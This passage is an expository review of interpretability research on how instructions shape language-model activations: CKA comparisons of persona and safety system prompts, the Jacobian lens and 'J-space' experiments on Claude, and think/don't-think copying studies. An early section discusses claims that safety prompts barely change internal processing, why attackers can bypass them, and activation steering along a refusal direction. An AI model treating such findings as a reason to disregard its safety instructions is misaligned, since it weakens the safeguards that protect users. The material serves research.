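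By this measure, safety prompts did not differ significantly from minimal ones. The contrast with persona prompts was just as strong in the largest models. Persona prompts changed 81.5% of layers in Llama 3.1 70B and safety prompts changed 9.1%, while in Qwen 2.5 72B the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%. Prompt length can't explain the difference, because the safety prompts were slightly longer on average. The share of changed layers also varied widely between models, from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo-2 7B, averaged over all prompt types.

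Usama and Chang then trained a probe to identify which of the five kinds of system prompt the model had received, using the difference between its activations with and without the prompt. The probe's accuracy averaged 97.8% and was at least 85% at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. They conclude that models register a safety prompt but do not deeply act on it, and that this helps explain why attackers can get around it.

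There were only 19 non-empty prompts, so if the same ones appeared in both the training and test data, the probe could have learned just to recognise each prompt by its wording. Even that would show that safety prompts leave a clear trace throughout the model. It is harder to establish that the model doesn't act on those prompts.

### What CKA ignores

Rotating all the activations together or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) points out that adding the same vector to every row doesn't change it either, because subtracting the column averages removes that vector.

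Usama and Chang's conclusion has a serious problem. If a safety prompt adds the same vector v to the activations at every token of the query, CKA is exactly 1, so the layer counts as unchanged. But adding a vector like this is a common way to steer a model, and it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. The probe would easily detect v, since it works on the difference between the two runs. So if the safety prompt were steering the model effectively, we would expect the prompt to be easy to detect and CKA to be near 1. Usama and Chang themselves cite Arditi and colleagues' (2024) finding that refusal depends on a single direction in the activations.

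The same problem affects another of their results. They compared the safety prompts with a prompt that removed all restrictions, and found that CKA rose and fell across the layers in almost the same way for both, with an average correlation of 0.997. They conclude that the two kinds of instruction engage identical pathways. But CKA measures how much a layer changed, not the direction of the change. A small change and its exact opposite give almost the same score, so two prompts could push the model in opposite directions and still show the same pattern of CKA across layers.

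CKA also depends mostly on the few directions in which the activations vary most. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that removing only the largest of these directions from artificial data lowered CKA from 1 to 0.27. CKA can also miss the loss of smaller directions that matter. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes a test in which researchers deleted the smallest directions from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and measured how well a probe could still tell positive from negative sentences. CKA tracked the probe's accuracy less well than two other similarity measures. A collapsed lung mentioned in one line of the findings may well account for only a small part of the variation. If so, an instruction could remove that information without lowering CKA much.

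CKA can also overstate how much a model has changed. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) showed that the score can easily be changed without substantially changing what the model does. The large figure for persona prompts is therefore not enough to prove that they change the model's computation in an important way.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports a further bias in the standard formula, which pushes the score towards 1 when a matrix has far more columns than rows. A short query might have a few dozen tokens, while the activations have thousands of dimensions. The bias would make every kind of prompt look less effective than it is, though it would not necessarily change how the prompts rank.

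### The 0.95 threshold

Usama and Chang defend their threshold by pointing out that CKA under identical prompts averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say this puts 0.95 about 300 standard deviations below the average, but the correct figure is about 16:

(0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003 ≈ 16

That is still far outside the noise, so the layers they count as changed almost certainly did change. But some of the layers they count as unchanged may have changed too. A layer with a CKA of 0.97 counts as unchanged, even though it is nine standard deviations below the average for identical prompts.

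The threshold also exaggerates differences between prompts. Usama and Chang prove that a small change in the activations lowers CKA roughly in proportion to the square of its size. Suppose one prompt lowers a layer's score to 0.92. A prompt that changes the activations half as much would lower the score by about a quarter as much, to 0.98, and would count as having no effect on that layer. The gap between 7.3% and 50.3% therefore doesn't mean that safety prompts have a seventh of the effect of persona prompts.

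Usama and Chang tried thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99 and found that the ranking of the models hardly changed. But the share of changed layers in OLMo-2 7B rose from 54.5% at the strictest threshold to 81.8% at the most lenient. This check compared models, so it doesn't show whether safety prompts would still look like minimal ones at 0.99.

### Patching and lines of code

To find out whether the changed layers affect behaviour, Usama and Chang ran a patching test on ten requests for Python code:

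1. Run the model with a system prompt and measure what share of the lines in its answer look like code, because they contain indentation, brackets or Python keywords.
2. Run it again, but replace the activations in the five layers with the lowest CKA with those from a run without the system prompt.
3. Do the same with the five layers with the highest CKA.

In 16 of the 17 models, patching the low-CKA layers changed the share of code lines by at least 0.01 more than patching the high-CKA layers, which was the threshold for passing. In the three largest models, patching the low-CKA layers changed the share by more than 0.42, while patching the high-CKA layers changed it by less than 0.03.

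The difference is large, but we would expect some of it anyway, because the two runs differ most in the layers with the lowest CKA, so swapping those activations disturbs the model most. The measure also doesn't distinguish a patch that restored the model's normal behaviour from one that broke it, since garbled text contains few lines of code too. And it could count answers in JSON, a data format that one of the system prompts required, as code because they are full of brackets.

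The test can't measure the effect of safety prompts, because counting lines of code doesn't show whether a model has become more careful. The 100 queries in the main experiment, which covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, have a similar weakness. An instruction to refuse requests about hacking rarely matters when someone asks for a fact or a story, whereas an instruction to speak like a Shakespearean actor applies to every answer. Safety prompts may have changed few layers because they were irrelevant to most of the queries. To show that models don't act on safety prompts, an experiment would need to include harmful requests and count how often the models refuse.

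Usama and Chang also found that the models with more changed layers gave more varied answers across the 20 prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that a prompt that changes few layers has little effect on the answer.

### How far the two studies conflict

Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions leave how a model processes its input largely stable, while Usama and Chang found that a one-line persona prompt changes the activations in half of a model's layers as it reads a query. Both can be right, because a probe may still be able to read a property from the activations after they change. For example, a probe trained separately for each kind of prompt can detect grammar even when it is encoded in a different direction. Probe accuracy can therefore stay the same even when CKA, a measure of similarity between sets of activations,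 is low. A high CKA also doesn't rule out the loss of a small signal.

The instructions also differed in kind, since Waldis's asked a question about a text and Usama and Chang's mostly told the model how to talk. Unlike "work up the nodule," which points the model to one of the findings, none of the persona prompts told it which part of the query mattered. The query in Usama and Chang's study was also the request the model was about to answer, so the activations at its last few tokens may already have contained preparation for a Shakespearean reply. If so, some of what they measured was the model starting to produce its answer.

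The evidence conflicts only if we take the title of Waldis's paper literally, as the claim that instructions do not shape processing at all. The persona results contradict that claim, and so does the 13-point drop on grammar when the text could not attend to the instruction. There is also evidence that asking a question in advance changes which labels appear in a model's activations while it reads. The more modest claim, that the information stays readable at the input's tokens, has held up so far, but mainly for properties the model was asked about.

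For the collapsed lung, one could make the probe test more informative by training the probe on the findings' tokens when the open instruction comes first, then applying it unchanged when the narrow instruction comes first. If the probe still worked, the narrow instruction would have left that signal largely unchanged. If it failed but a new probe trained with the narrow instruction worked, the signal would still be there in a different form, and the attention heads that normally retrieve it might no longer detect it.

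## What makes an internal concept available for report?

A probe might detect a collapsed lung in a model's activations even if the model could not put that information into words. The probe needs only a pattern that differs between patients with and without the condition. To mention the finding, the model needs a pattern that its later layers can turn into words such as "collapsed" or "emergency". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for finding such patterns. They tested it mainly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

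### The Jacobian lens

A small change to the residual stream at one token in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that token and later ones. This makes some words more likely and others less likely. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes this effect. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with one number in the middle-layer vector.

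In a single prompt, the effect depends on what the prompt does with the information. If the question is how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a nudge towards "spider" may mostly make "eight" more likely. Averaging over many unrelated texts leaves what the nudge does in general, which is to make the model more likely to talk about spiders. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

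J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over all texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation h, one multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before unembedding. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later.

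The logit lens uses the same formula without J_ℓ. It treats a middle-layer vector as if it were already in the final layer's format, so the two lenses nearly agree in the last layers and differ in earlier ones. In *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face's website, Dlouapre (2026) applied both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the J-lens's top word in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

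In most layers, the J-lens predicts the model's next token worse than the logit lens does. That is acceptable because the J-lens is meant to find the concepts the model is working with on the way to an answer. To check that the model uses these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model. The answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither animal appeared in the prompt or the answer.

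### From the lens to the J-space

The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so with enough of these directions one could reconstruct almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually at most 25, and only with positive weights:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k + remainder

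The weighted sum is the activation's J-space part, and the J-space is the set of all such sums. The same numbers hold both the J-space part and the remainder, so the J-space is not a separate place in the model.

In Sonnet, the J-space has meaningful contents only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly show the next token. Even between those points, the J-space part explains at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. Much of the remainder seems to be bookkeeping, such as whether the current token is the first digit of a page range.

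### Swapping a concept before the report

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and Sonnet answered "Soccer". The researchers then exchanged the activation's coordinates along two lens directions, one for soccer and one for rugby:

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c), where c = V⁺h

V holds the two directions, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and c holds the two coordinates. Everything outside these directions stays the same. Sonnet now reported that it had thought of rugby.

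The lens is built from effects on the output, so we would expect its directions to have some influence on what the model says. A harder test is whether the rest of a concept's representation can also influence the output. The researchers recorded Sonnet's activations for "Tell me about" followed by a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the resulting vector into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then repeated the swap with each part.

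| What they swapped | New word among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% |
| Rest of the concept | 5% |

The measure is fairly generous because the new word only had to be among the five most likely answers. The researchers also scaled every change to the same size. The J-space part normally accounts for 6–7% of the variance, which makes it about a quarter as long as the rest, so the scaling made it about four times stronger relative to the rest than usual. The result therefore shows that a given amount of change affects the report much more inside the J-space than outside it, but not how much each part contributes at its normal strength.

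The small effect of the rest of the concept might also depend on the J-space, if later layers detected the concept in that remainder and wrote it into the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap while clamping the relevant lens coordinates to their values from the unaltered run. The effect fell to zero. The method may partly guarantee this result. In the last layers, a word's lens direction is almost the same as the direction that raises its logit, so a clamp that reached those layers would prevent the model from saying "Rugby" by any route.

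The same control is more convincing for questions that take two steps, where the clamped concept isn't the answer. In one prompt, Sonnet had to work out that a description referred to China and then answer a question about China. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers clamped the concept's lens coordinates. So the rest of the representation seems to affect the answer mostly through the J-space.

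### Heads that relay concepts

A concept that appears at one token may have to reach a much later token before the model can report it. In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. They added the lens direction for "lightning" at the tokens of the user's message. Sonnet reported lightning when the prompt called for an answer, but didn't say the word earlier in its reply.

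Gurnee and colleagues used only the model's weights to find the attention heads that carry such concepts between positions. They passed lens directions through each head's value and output matrices and gave the head two scores. One measured how much the head amplified these directions compared with random ones. The other measured how faithfully it copied them, for example whether the output for "lightning" still resembled "lightning" more than other words. They call the top 1% of heads broadcast heads.

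Ablating the relay heads reduced the rate at which Sonnet reported an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while ablating random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. On ordinary text, ablating the relay heads changed Sonnet's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The researchers had chosen the relay heads without looking at any reports, so the selection can't explain the result. But they injected the concept, whereas a finding that the model infers from a scan might reach the answer through other heads.

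The weights also suggest that relaying a concept is partly separate from selecting which concept to relay. J-space directions interact strongly with the value and output matrices of attention heads, which determine what a head carries, and less with the query and key matrices, which determine which positions it attends to. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown what determines whether a concept enters the J-space, but they have good evidence that the task affects it.

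### The same passage under two questions

Telling a model to concentrate on a concept or ignore it changes how often the concept appears in the J-space. For the collapsed lung example, it matters more whether a question can have this effect without naming the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before the same short passage, then applied the lens at every token of the passage as Sonnet read it. One passage ended where the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, Sonnet answered with an adjective, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the top ten lens words anywhere in the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, Sonnet answered "adjective", and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions.

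A passage about past events showed the same pattern. Sonnet continued it in the past tense, so it must have registered the tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about when the events took place. Four more passages tested British or American spelling, formality, tone, and whether an upcoming clause was singular or plural. When asked for the next word, Sonnet always gave one that fitted the property, but the property's name appeared in the lens at few or no positions. When the question asked for the property's name, it appeared at several positions.

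The passage was identical under both questions, so the difference must come from what preceded it. But a question about parts of speech contains the phrase "part of speech", which could evoke words such as "adjective" by association. In a separate experiment, merely mentioning a concept put it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to think about it. If association alone explained the difference, we would expect "noun" and "verb" to appear about as often as "adjective". The researchers counted only the positions where the correct label appeared, so their counts can't rule out that explanation.

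### A line of 46 characters

Association is a less likely explanation for the results of Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on line length, because the lens has to show the right number. When a model continues a text whose lines are roughly equal in length, it breaks its own lines at about the right place, so it must keep track of how long each line is. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet one such passage with three different tasks and looked for numbers among the top three lens words at each position. They then repeated each task while replacing every number in the forties that appeared in the J-space with the corresponding number in the sixties.

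| Task | Positions with numbers in the lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | Line breaks at about the right place | No change |
| Give the line's length | 20 | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | More than 20 | "F" | "S" |

An exact replacement would have given 66, so the swap didn't fully control the answer. But the pattern was clear and similar across 11 passages. Numbers were almost entirely absent from the lens while the model continued the text, and they appeared when an answer required them.

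In the first-letter task, Sonnet never writes the number, yet numbers appeared in the lens at more positions than when it did write the number. The J-space therefore contains concepts that the model needs for another step, as well as words it is about to say. In this task, that step is turning 46 into "forty-six" and taking the first letter.

The question may have done more than move an existing number into the J-space. To break a line in the right place, a model might need only a rough estimate of how close it is to the margin. It would then already have the information needed for the number, but could work out "46" only when asked.

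### In the J-space but not in the answer

A concept can also be in the J-space without affecting what the model does. In one experiment, Sonnet processed Spanish passages that never named their language. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage.

They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question. Sonnet now identified the passage as French, and its example of an author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted into the Spanish text. The results were much the same for eight passages in different languages.

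If "emergency" appeared in the lens while a model wrote its nodule work-up, the model could probably report the concept if asked, but that would not be enough to show that the concept influenced the work-up.

Both the task and the model's training can affect what enters. In one prompt, a user wrote that they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that their pain was gone. Well before the user's request, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe" and "safely". When applied to the model before Anthropic's assistant training, the lens showed words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses. The trained model apparently assesses danger while it reads, even without a question about it. But no narrow instruction came first in this prompt, so it isn't clear whether an instruction such as "work up the nodule" would prevent a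 similar assessment of the lung.

### How much fits at once

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many lens directions are active at once by adding them one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The typical number was about 25.

But many of these directions express the same idea. When Sonnet read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were in the J-space at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was in the J-space after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. The J-space evidently held the category rather than the separate items. When colours followed the animals, a single colour displaced most of the animal words.

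The limit also depends on what the model is doing. While copying an unrelated sentence, Sonnet could concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals at once, and both often appeared at the same token. Fruit and mental arithmetic rarely appeared together. At tokens where one was present, the other was present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that took them from separate prompts. The arithmetic result appeared somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only extra task, and in 72% when the model also had to think about fruit.

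Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory of the human brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post for general readers, likens the J-space to the brain activity that people can describe and use deliberately. Anthropic also invited outside comments, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, use the workspace's limited capacity to explain why people overlook the gorilla.

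They thought 25 concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items that people can hold in working memory, and suspected that many were redundant. The list experiments, which the researchers added after seeing a first draft of the commentary, support that suspicion. Dehaene and Naccache also objected that the paper had not shown all-or-nothing entry, which they consider typical of conscious access in the brain. The researchers responded with another experiment, in which they replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two names:

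e_mixed = (1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

Here e_A and e_B are the vectors the model looks up for the two names. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with α. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This is fairly good evidence of a threshold, but the threshold also appeared in the activation as a whole and was only somewhat sharper in the J-space part.

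These results qualify Shin's claim that transformers lack the limited attentional capacity that makes people miss things. The J-space has limited capacity, and a detailed work-up could fill it with nodule-related concepts. But each token position has its own J-space, and attention heads can retrieve information from the findings at any time. A nodule and a collapsed lung are also closely related, so both should fit in the J-space more easily than animals and colours would. Limited capacity alone is therefore a weak explanation for the omission.

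### What an instruction leaves unchanged

An appendix to the paper tests whether instructions also change the part of the activations outside the J-space. The researchers told Sonnet to imagine that the JavaScript it was about to read was Python, and measured how strongly the lens showed "python". They also took a probe that distinguished real Python from other code, removed its J-space part, and used what remained as a second measure. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each.

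The instruction typically raised the imagined property in the lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens's list.

This shows that the model can represent what the text is separately from what the instruction asks it to think about. It doesn't show that instructions change nothing outside the J-space, because each probe looked only for the pattern that real Python or a real past tense produces. The model might well represent imagined Python with a different pattern outside the J-space. An instruction to imagine something false also differs from a question about something true, because a model that actually mistook JavaScript for Python would be making an error.

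### Stable information in a changing form

Waldis and colleagues found that the kind of prompt made almost no difference to how well a probe could read properties such as grammaticality from a text's tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that a property's name appeared at a passage's tokens mainly when the question was about that property. The two findings are compatible if the model encodes the property regardless of the question, and the question determines whether the model also encodes it in a form it can report.

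Waldis's probes read the whole activation, of which the J-space part is only a small share. If the rest already allowed a probe to tell good grammar from bad, adding the word "ungrammatical" would give the probe little new information, so its accuracy would stay about the same even though the model had become much more likely to report the problem.

This might also explain why the models in Waldis's study became less accurate on grammar when the text's tokens were blocked from attending to the instruction, while the probe was hardly affected. The instruction may have caused the model, as it read the text, to write something like "ungrammatical" into the J-space, where later tokens could use it. Blocking attention to the instruction would then remove that label, but the probe could still detect the evidence for it.

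No one has yet tested this explanation by using both methods on the same model and texts. Waldis's main models were small and open, while Gurnee's were commercial and much more capable. Acharya's results for word length also suggest that the information isn't always constant. The two findings probably agree for properties that a model needs anyway to understand a text, and agree less well for properties it doesn't need.

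A collapsed lung could belong to either group. The term appears in the written findings, so the model has the word whatever the task. But the model has to infer that the patient is in immediate danger, and a narrow instruction might keep that inference out of the J-space or prevent the model from making it at all.

A model may not need the J-space just to report a word. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, Sonnet could still answer questions by picking out a phrase from a passage, but it became much worse at summarising and multi-step reasoning. However, they did not remove the directions for any word the model was about to say, which would have made copying easier. If copying does not require the J-space, a model could mention the pneumothorax just by repeating the findings, and the J-space would matter more for recognising that the pneumothorax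 is too important to leave out.

### What the lens can miss

The lens has a direction only for single tokens, and many medical terms consist of several. It showed the fragment "black" on a prompt about blackmail and "phot" on a question that involved photosynthesis. For a pneumothorax, it might show a fragment that is easy to overlook or an unrelated word that begins the same way.

Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial solution, the template lens. They had Claude write passages that each led up to a particular word, averaged the model's activations just before that word, and compared that average with those for other words. The resulting direction works about as well for long words as for short ones. But this lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the steps before it. One also has to choose the words in advance, though that would matter little in radiology, where one could list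 the dangerous findings beforehand.

Even a complete list of words wouldn't show how the words relate. For example, radiology reports often state that there is no pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A readout with "collapsed", "lung" and "no" wouldn't show whether the model represents the lung as collapsed or not. Researchers also can't interpret some readouts, and they don't know whether these are noise or concepts with no simple name. So when a word is missing from the lens readout, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

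Dlouapre makes a similar point about the linear approximation and about anything the model represents in a form it can't put into words. When the researchers replaced one concept with another in prompts that used it in different ways, such as asking for a country's capital or its language, the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Dlouapre takes this as meaningful evidence that different operations use the same concept, but not that the concept fully controls the answer. Results also varied widely by type of concept. At normal strength, swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 trials and swaps of numbers in none.

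In another invited commentary, Butlin and colleagues accept that the model can report and reason with some of its representations much more easily than others, but they are less sure that these representations form a single workspace. The lens selects directions that strongly affect later output, so their influence on many parts of the model is partly to be expected. That influence could come through separate, largely unrelated mechanisms. This matters for the collapsed lung because a single workspace would give researchers one place to look, while separate mechanisms might handle medical findings in their own way.

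### Results on open models

The remaining commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate concepts in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. Nanda expects the lens to be less reliable for changing a model than for reading it, because any error in a direction goes into the model along with the concept.

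Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping a concept before a report had a weak effect in the expected direction, and telling the model what to think about had a moderate one. The lens also found unspoken concepts in translation tasks and in text with spelling mistakes. But in two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so these questions provided little evidence of a separate intermediate step. The experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed. Nanda considers mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities plausible explanations, but it may also be that some of Gurnee's findings don't apply to every model.

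The Qwen experiments also illustrate how much the lens depends on a model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The lens showed such phrases when a sentence was ambiguous, such as a pun or a line of poetry without context. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise the pun or continue the rhyme, though Nanda calls these results preliminary. An English vocabulary has no single token for the same thought, so the lens could miss the thought even if it were present in the model.

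Other work on open models has mostly made the method easier to use. According to Dlouapre, the website Neuronpedia has published lenses for dozens of open models. *JLence*, a from-scratch implementation, covers four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, and its Jacobians agree with direct numerical estimates to within about 1–2%. This confirms that the calculation is right, but it is harder to show that a model uses the concepts the lens finds.

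The most useful test for the collapsed lung may not need an open model. Gurnee and colleagues also studied Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned the dangerous finding in about half of Shin's nodule work-ups. Anthropic could apply the lens to those texts and check whether words for danger appear at the findings' tokens when Haiku mentions the lung and are missing when it doesn't.

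## What happens inside when a model is told to ignore something?

The doctor could also add "do not mention the pneumothorax" to the request, naming the thing the model should leave out. Several studies have examined the internals of models given instructions like this. Most use a simpler task, in which the model copies a sentence and is told to think, or not to think, about something unrelated.

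### Thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude models a sentence to write out and told them either to think about aquariums or not to think about them while writing it. The sentence was unrelated to aquariums and was the same in both cases, so the instruction's effect has to be in the activations.

To look for it, Lindsey used the kind of concept vector that Gurnee and colleagues later borrowed. With h as the activation just before the model's reply, the vector for "aquariums" is

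v = h("Tell me about aquariums") − average of h("Tell me about w") over 100 other words w

The next step was to measure how closely the activation h at each token of the copied sentence pointed in the direction of v:

cos(h, v) = h · v / (|h| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline.

The instruction to think about aquariums produced a clear similarity about two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1's layers, especially at certain tokens. The instruction not to think about them produced much less, though still slightly more than zero. The basic result was the same in all the Claude models Lindsey tested.

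The gap was much smaller or absent when the prompt only remarked that the user often, or rarely, thinks about aquariums, so it does not come just from putting the word in a positive or negative sentence. Incentives, such as promising a reward for thinking about aquariums, had much the same effect as telling the model to do it.

The vector comes from a point where the model is about to talk about aquariums, so it may reflect both the subject and a readiness to discuss it. The measurements also come from tokens the model is writing. In the radiology example, the equivalent would be finding the collapsed lung in the activations while the model writes about the nodule.

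### The same result in small models

In 2026, researchers repeated the experiment on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. In every model, the word measured above the baseline when the model was told to think about it, and close to the baseline when it was told not to. The gap usually appeared in the second half of the layers.

To compare models, they took each word's gap at the layer where it was largest and divided it by its standard deviation across sentences. The result showed no clear trend with model size, but each family had only a few models, so they could have missed a modest trend.

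Lindsey presented the experiment as a test of whether models can control their own internal states, which sounds like an advanced ability. But if the smallest models do about as well on it as the largest, a simple mechanism seems more likely.

### Concepts that fade before the last layer

In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the similarity to "aquariums" fell back to the baseline by the last layer, but in some other models it stayed above the baseline to the end. Among the open models, the fading was clearest in the two largest Qwen3 models and did not appear in any version of Tulu 3. The fading also varied by word within a model, since "mirrors" faded in Qwen3 14B but "denim" did not.

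A concept can remain in the last layer without appearing in the model's output if it is too weak to outweigh the correct next word. The Qwen and Gemma models were very likely to copy the whole sentence correctly under either instruction.

Lindsey suggests that the concept fades because more capable models are more confident about the next word, and this confidence drowns out everything else. The replication tested this with the logit lens. Confidence usually rose before the concept declined, but across words, a later rise did not reliably go with a later decline, and the correlation was significant in only two models. This was a weak test because confidence rose at nearly the same layer for every word, which left little variation to compare with the timing of the decline.

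### Does the instruction tag tokens?

Some attention heads probably attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, which carries a little of "aquariums" to every later position. Lindsey thinks this may be why the concept appears in an unrelated sentence at all. To explain the gap between the two instructions, Lindsey proposes that the model also computes how much attention a token or sentence should get, and stores the result in a form that affects the keys. This would act as a tag that makes attention heads attend to it more or less. The mechanism may have developed for instructions to talk about a topic, and "think about" may simply reuse it.

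The wording of the prompts limits where such a tag could be. In "Don't think about aquariums", the "don't" comes first, so the tokens of "aquariums" could carry the tag. But in the incentive prompts, the word comes before the reward or punishment, so the causal mask makes the activations at "aquariums" the same whichever one follows. The gap still appeared, at about the same size in Opus 4.1 and somewhat smaller in the open models. In these prompts, the tag would have to be on a later token that contains information about the word, such as "rewarded". Or there may be no tag, and the tokens of the copied sentence may have different queries instead.

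Sen Sharma and colleagues separated these possibilities for lists by moving queries and keys between runs, and the same approach would work here. The reward and punishment prompts suit this test because they differ by a single word. One could move the keys at the instruction's tokens from the reward run into the punishment run, leaving the values unchanged. If the tagging hypothesis is right, the heads should attend more to the instruction, and the concept should become stronger in the copied sentence. If moving the queries has this effect instead, the runs differ in which keys the heads' queries match. If moving the values is the only change that strengthens the concept, the heads attend equally to the instruction in both runs but carry different information from it.

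The hypothesis also predicts that the same heads matter when the model openly writes about aquariums. The replication included none of these tests. Its results in small models are evidence against a sophisticated explanation, but they do not support tagging over other simple explanations.

There is some indirect evidence that the effect depends on the model having a name to retrieve. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) had ten open models repeat a fixed sentence for 30 turns while trying to raise or lower a score computed from their activations. The models saw the score after each turn. Seven models showed no control. For the other three, the final scores under the two goals differed by at most 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025)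 also reports much weaker control over activations when the sentence is fixed than when the model chooses its own words.

An instruction to think about aquariums contains a word that attention heads can carry forward, while an instruction to raise a score does not. This could explain why the first works much better. But the scoring task was also harder because most of the scores measured directions with no simple meaning.

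The concept doesn't reach every token equally. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tested two models that handle text and images, using a method that turns their activations into pictures. When Show-o2 was told to think about an object while copying sentences, the object appeared at 105 combinations of token and layer, 97 of them at the word "the". In HunyuanImage-3.0, 12 of the 13 combinations were at the final full stop. The object almost never appeared without the instruction. The search covered only three layers, but the results suggest that an average over a whole sentence can hide a concept that is strong in one or two places.

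### Focus, ignore and don't think

Gurnee and colleagues used a similar copying task but measured the concept with the J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. In some trials the model had to think about a category, such as citrus fruits, and in others it had to work out an expression, such as 3² − 2. A trial counted as positive if the target was the top lens word at any layer and any token of the copy.

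When Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", the lens's top word at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly", was "orange" in several layers. While the model did the arithmetic, the lens showed "nine" at the same fragment, then "seven" in later layers.

Without any instruction, the target concept appeared in almost no trials. When models were told to focus on it, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and that share was generally larger in larger models. When they were told to ignore it, the rate was well below that but clearly above zero. So telling a model to ignore something can introduce a concept that would otherwise have been absent.

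The comparison with no instruction removes both the instruction to ignore the concept and the concept's name, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried prompts that only mentioned the concept. They used five to eight phrasings of each kind of prompt. The table summarises the results for categories and arithmetic.

| Prompt | How often the target appeared |
|---|---|
| No instruction | Almost never |
| "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below a bare mention, but above zero |
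| "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as a bare mention |
| A bare mention of X | In most trials |
| "Concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than a bare mention |

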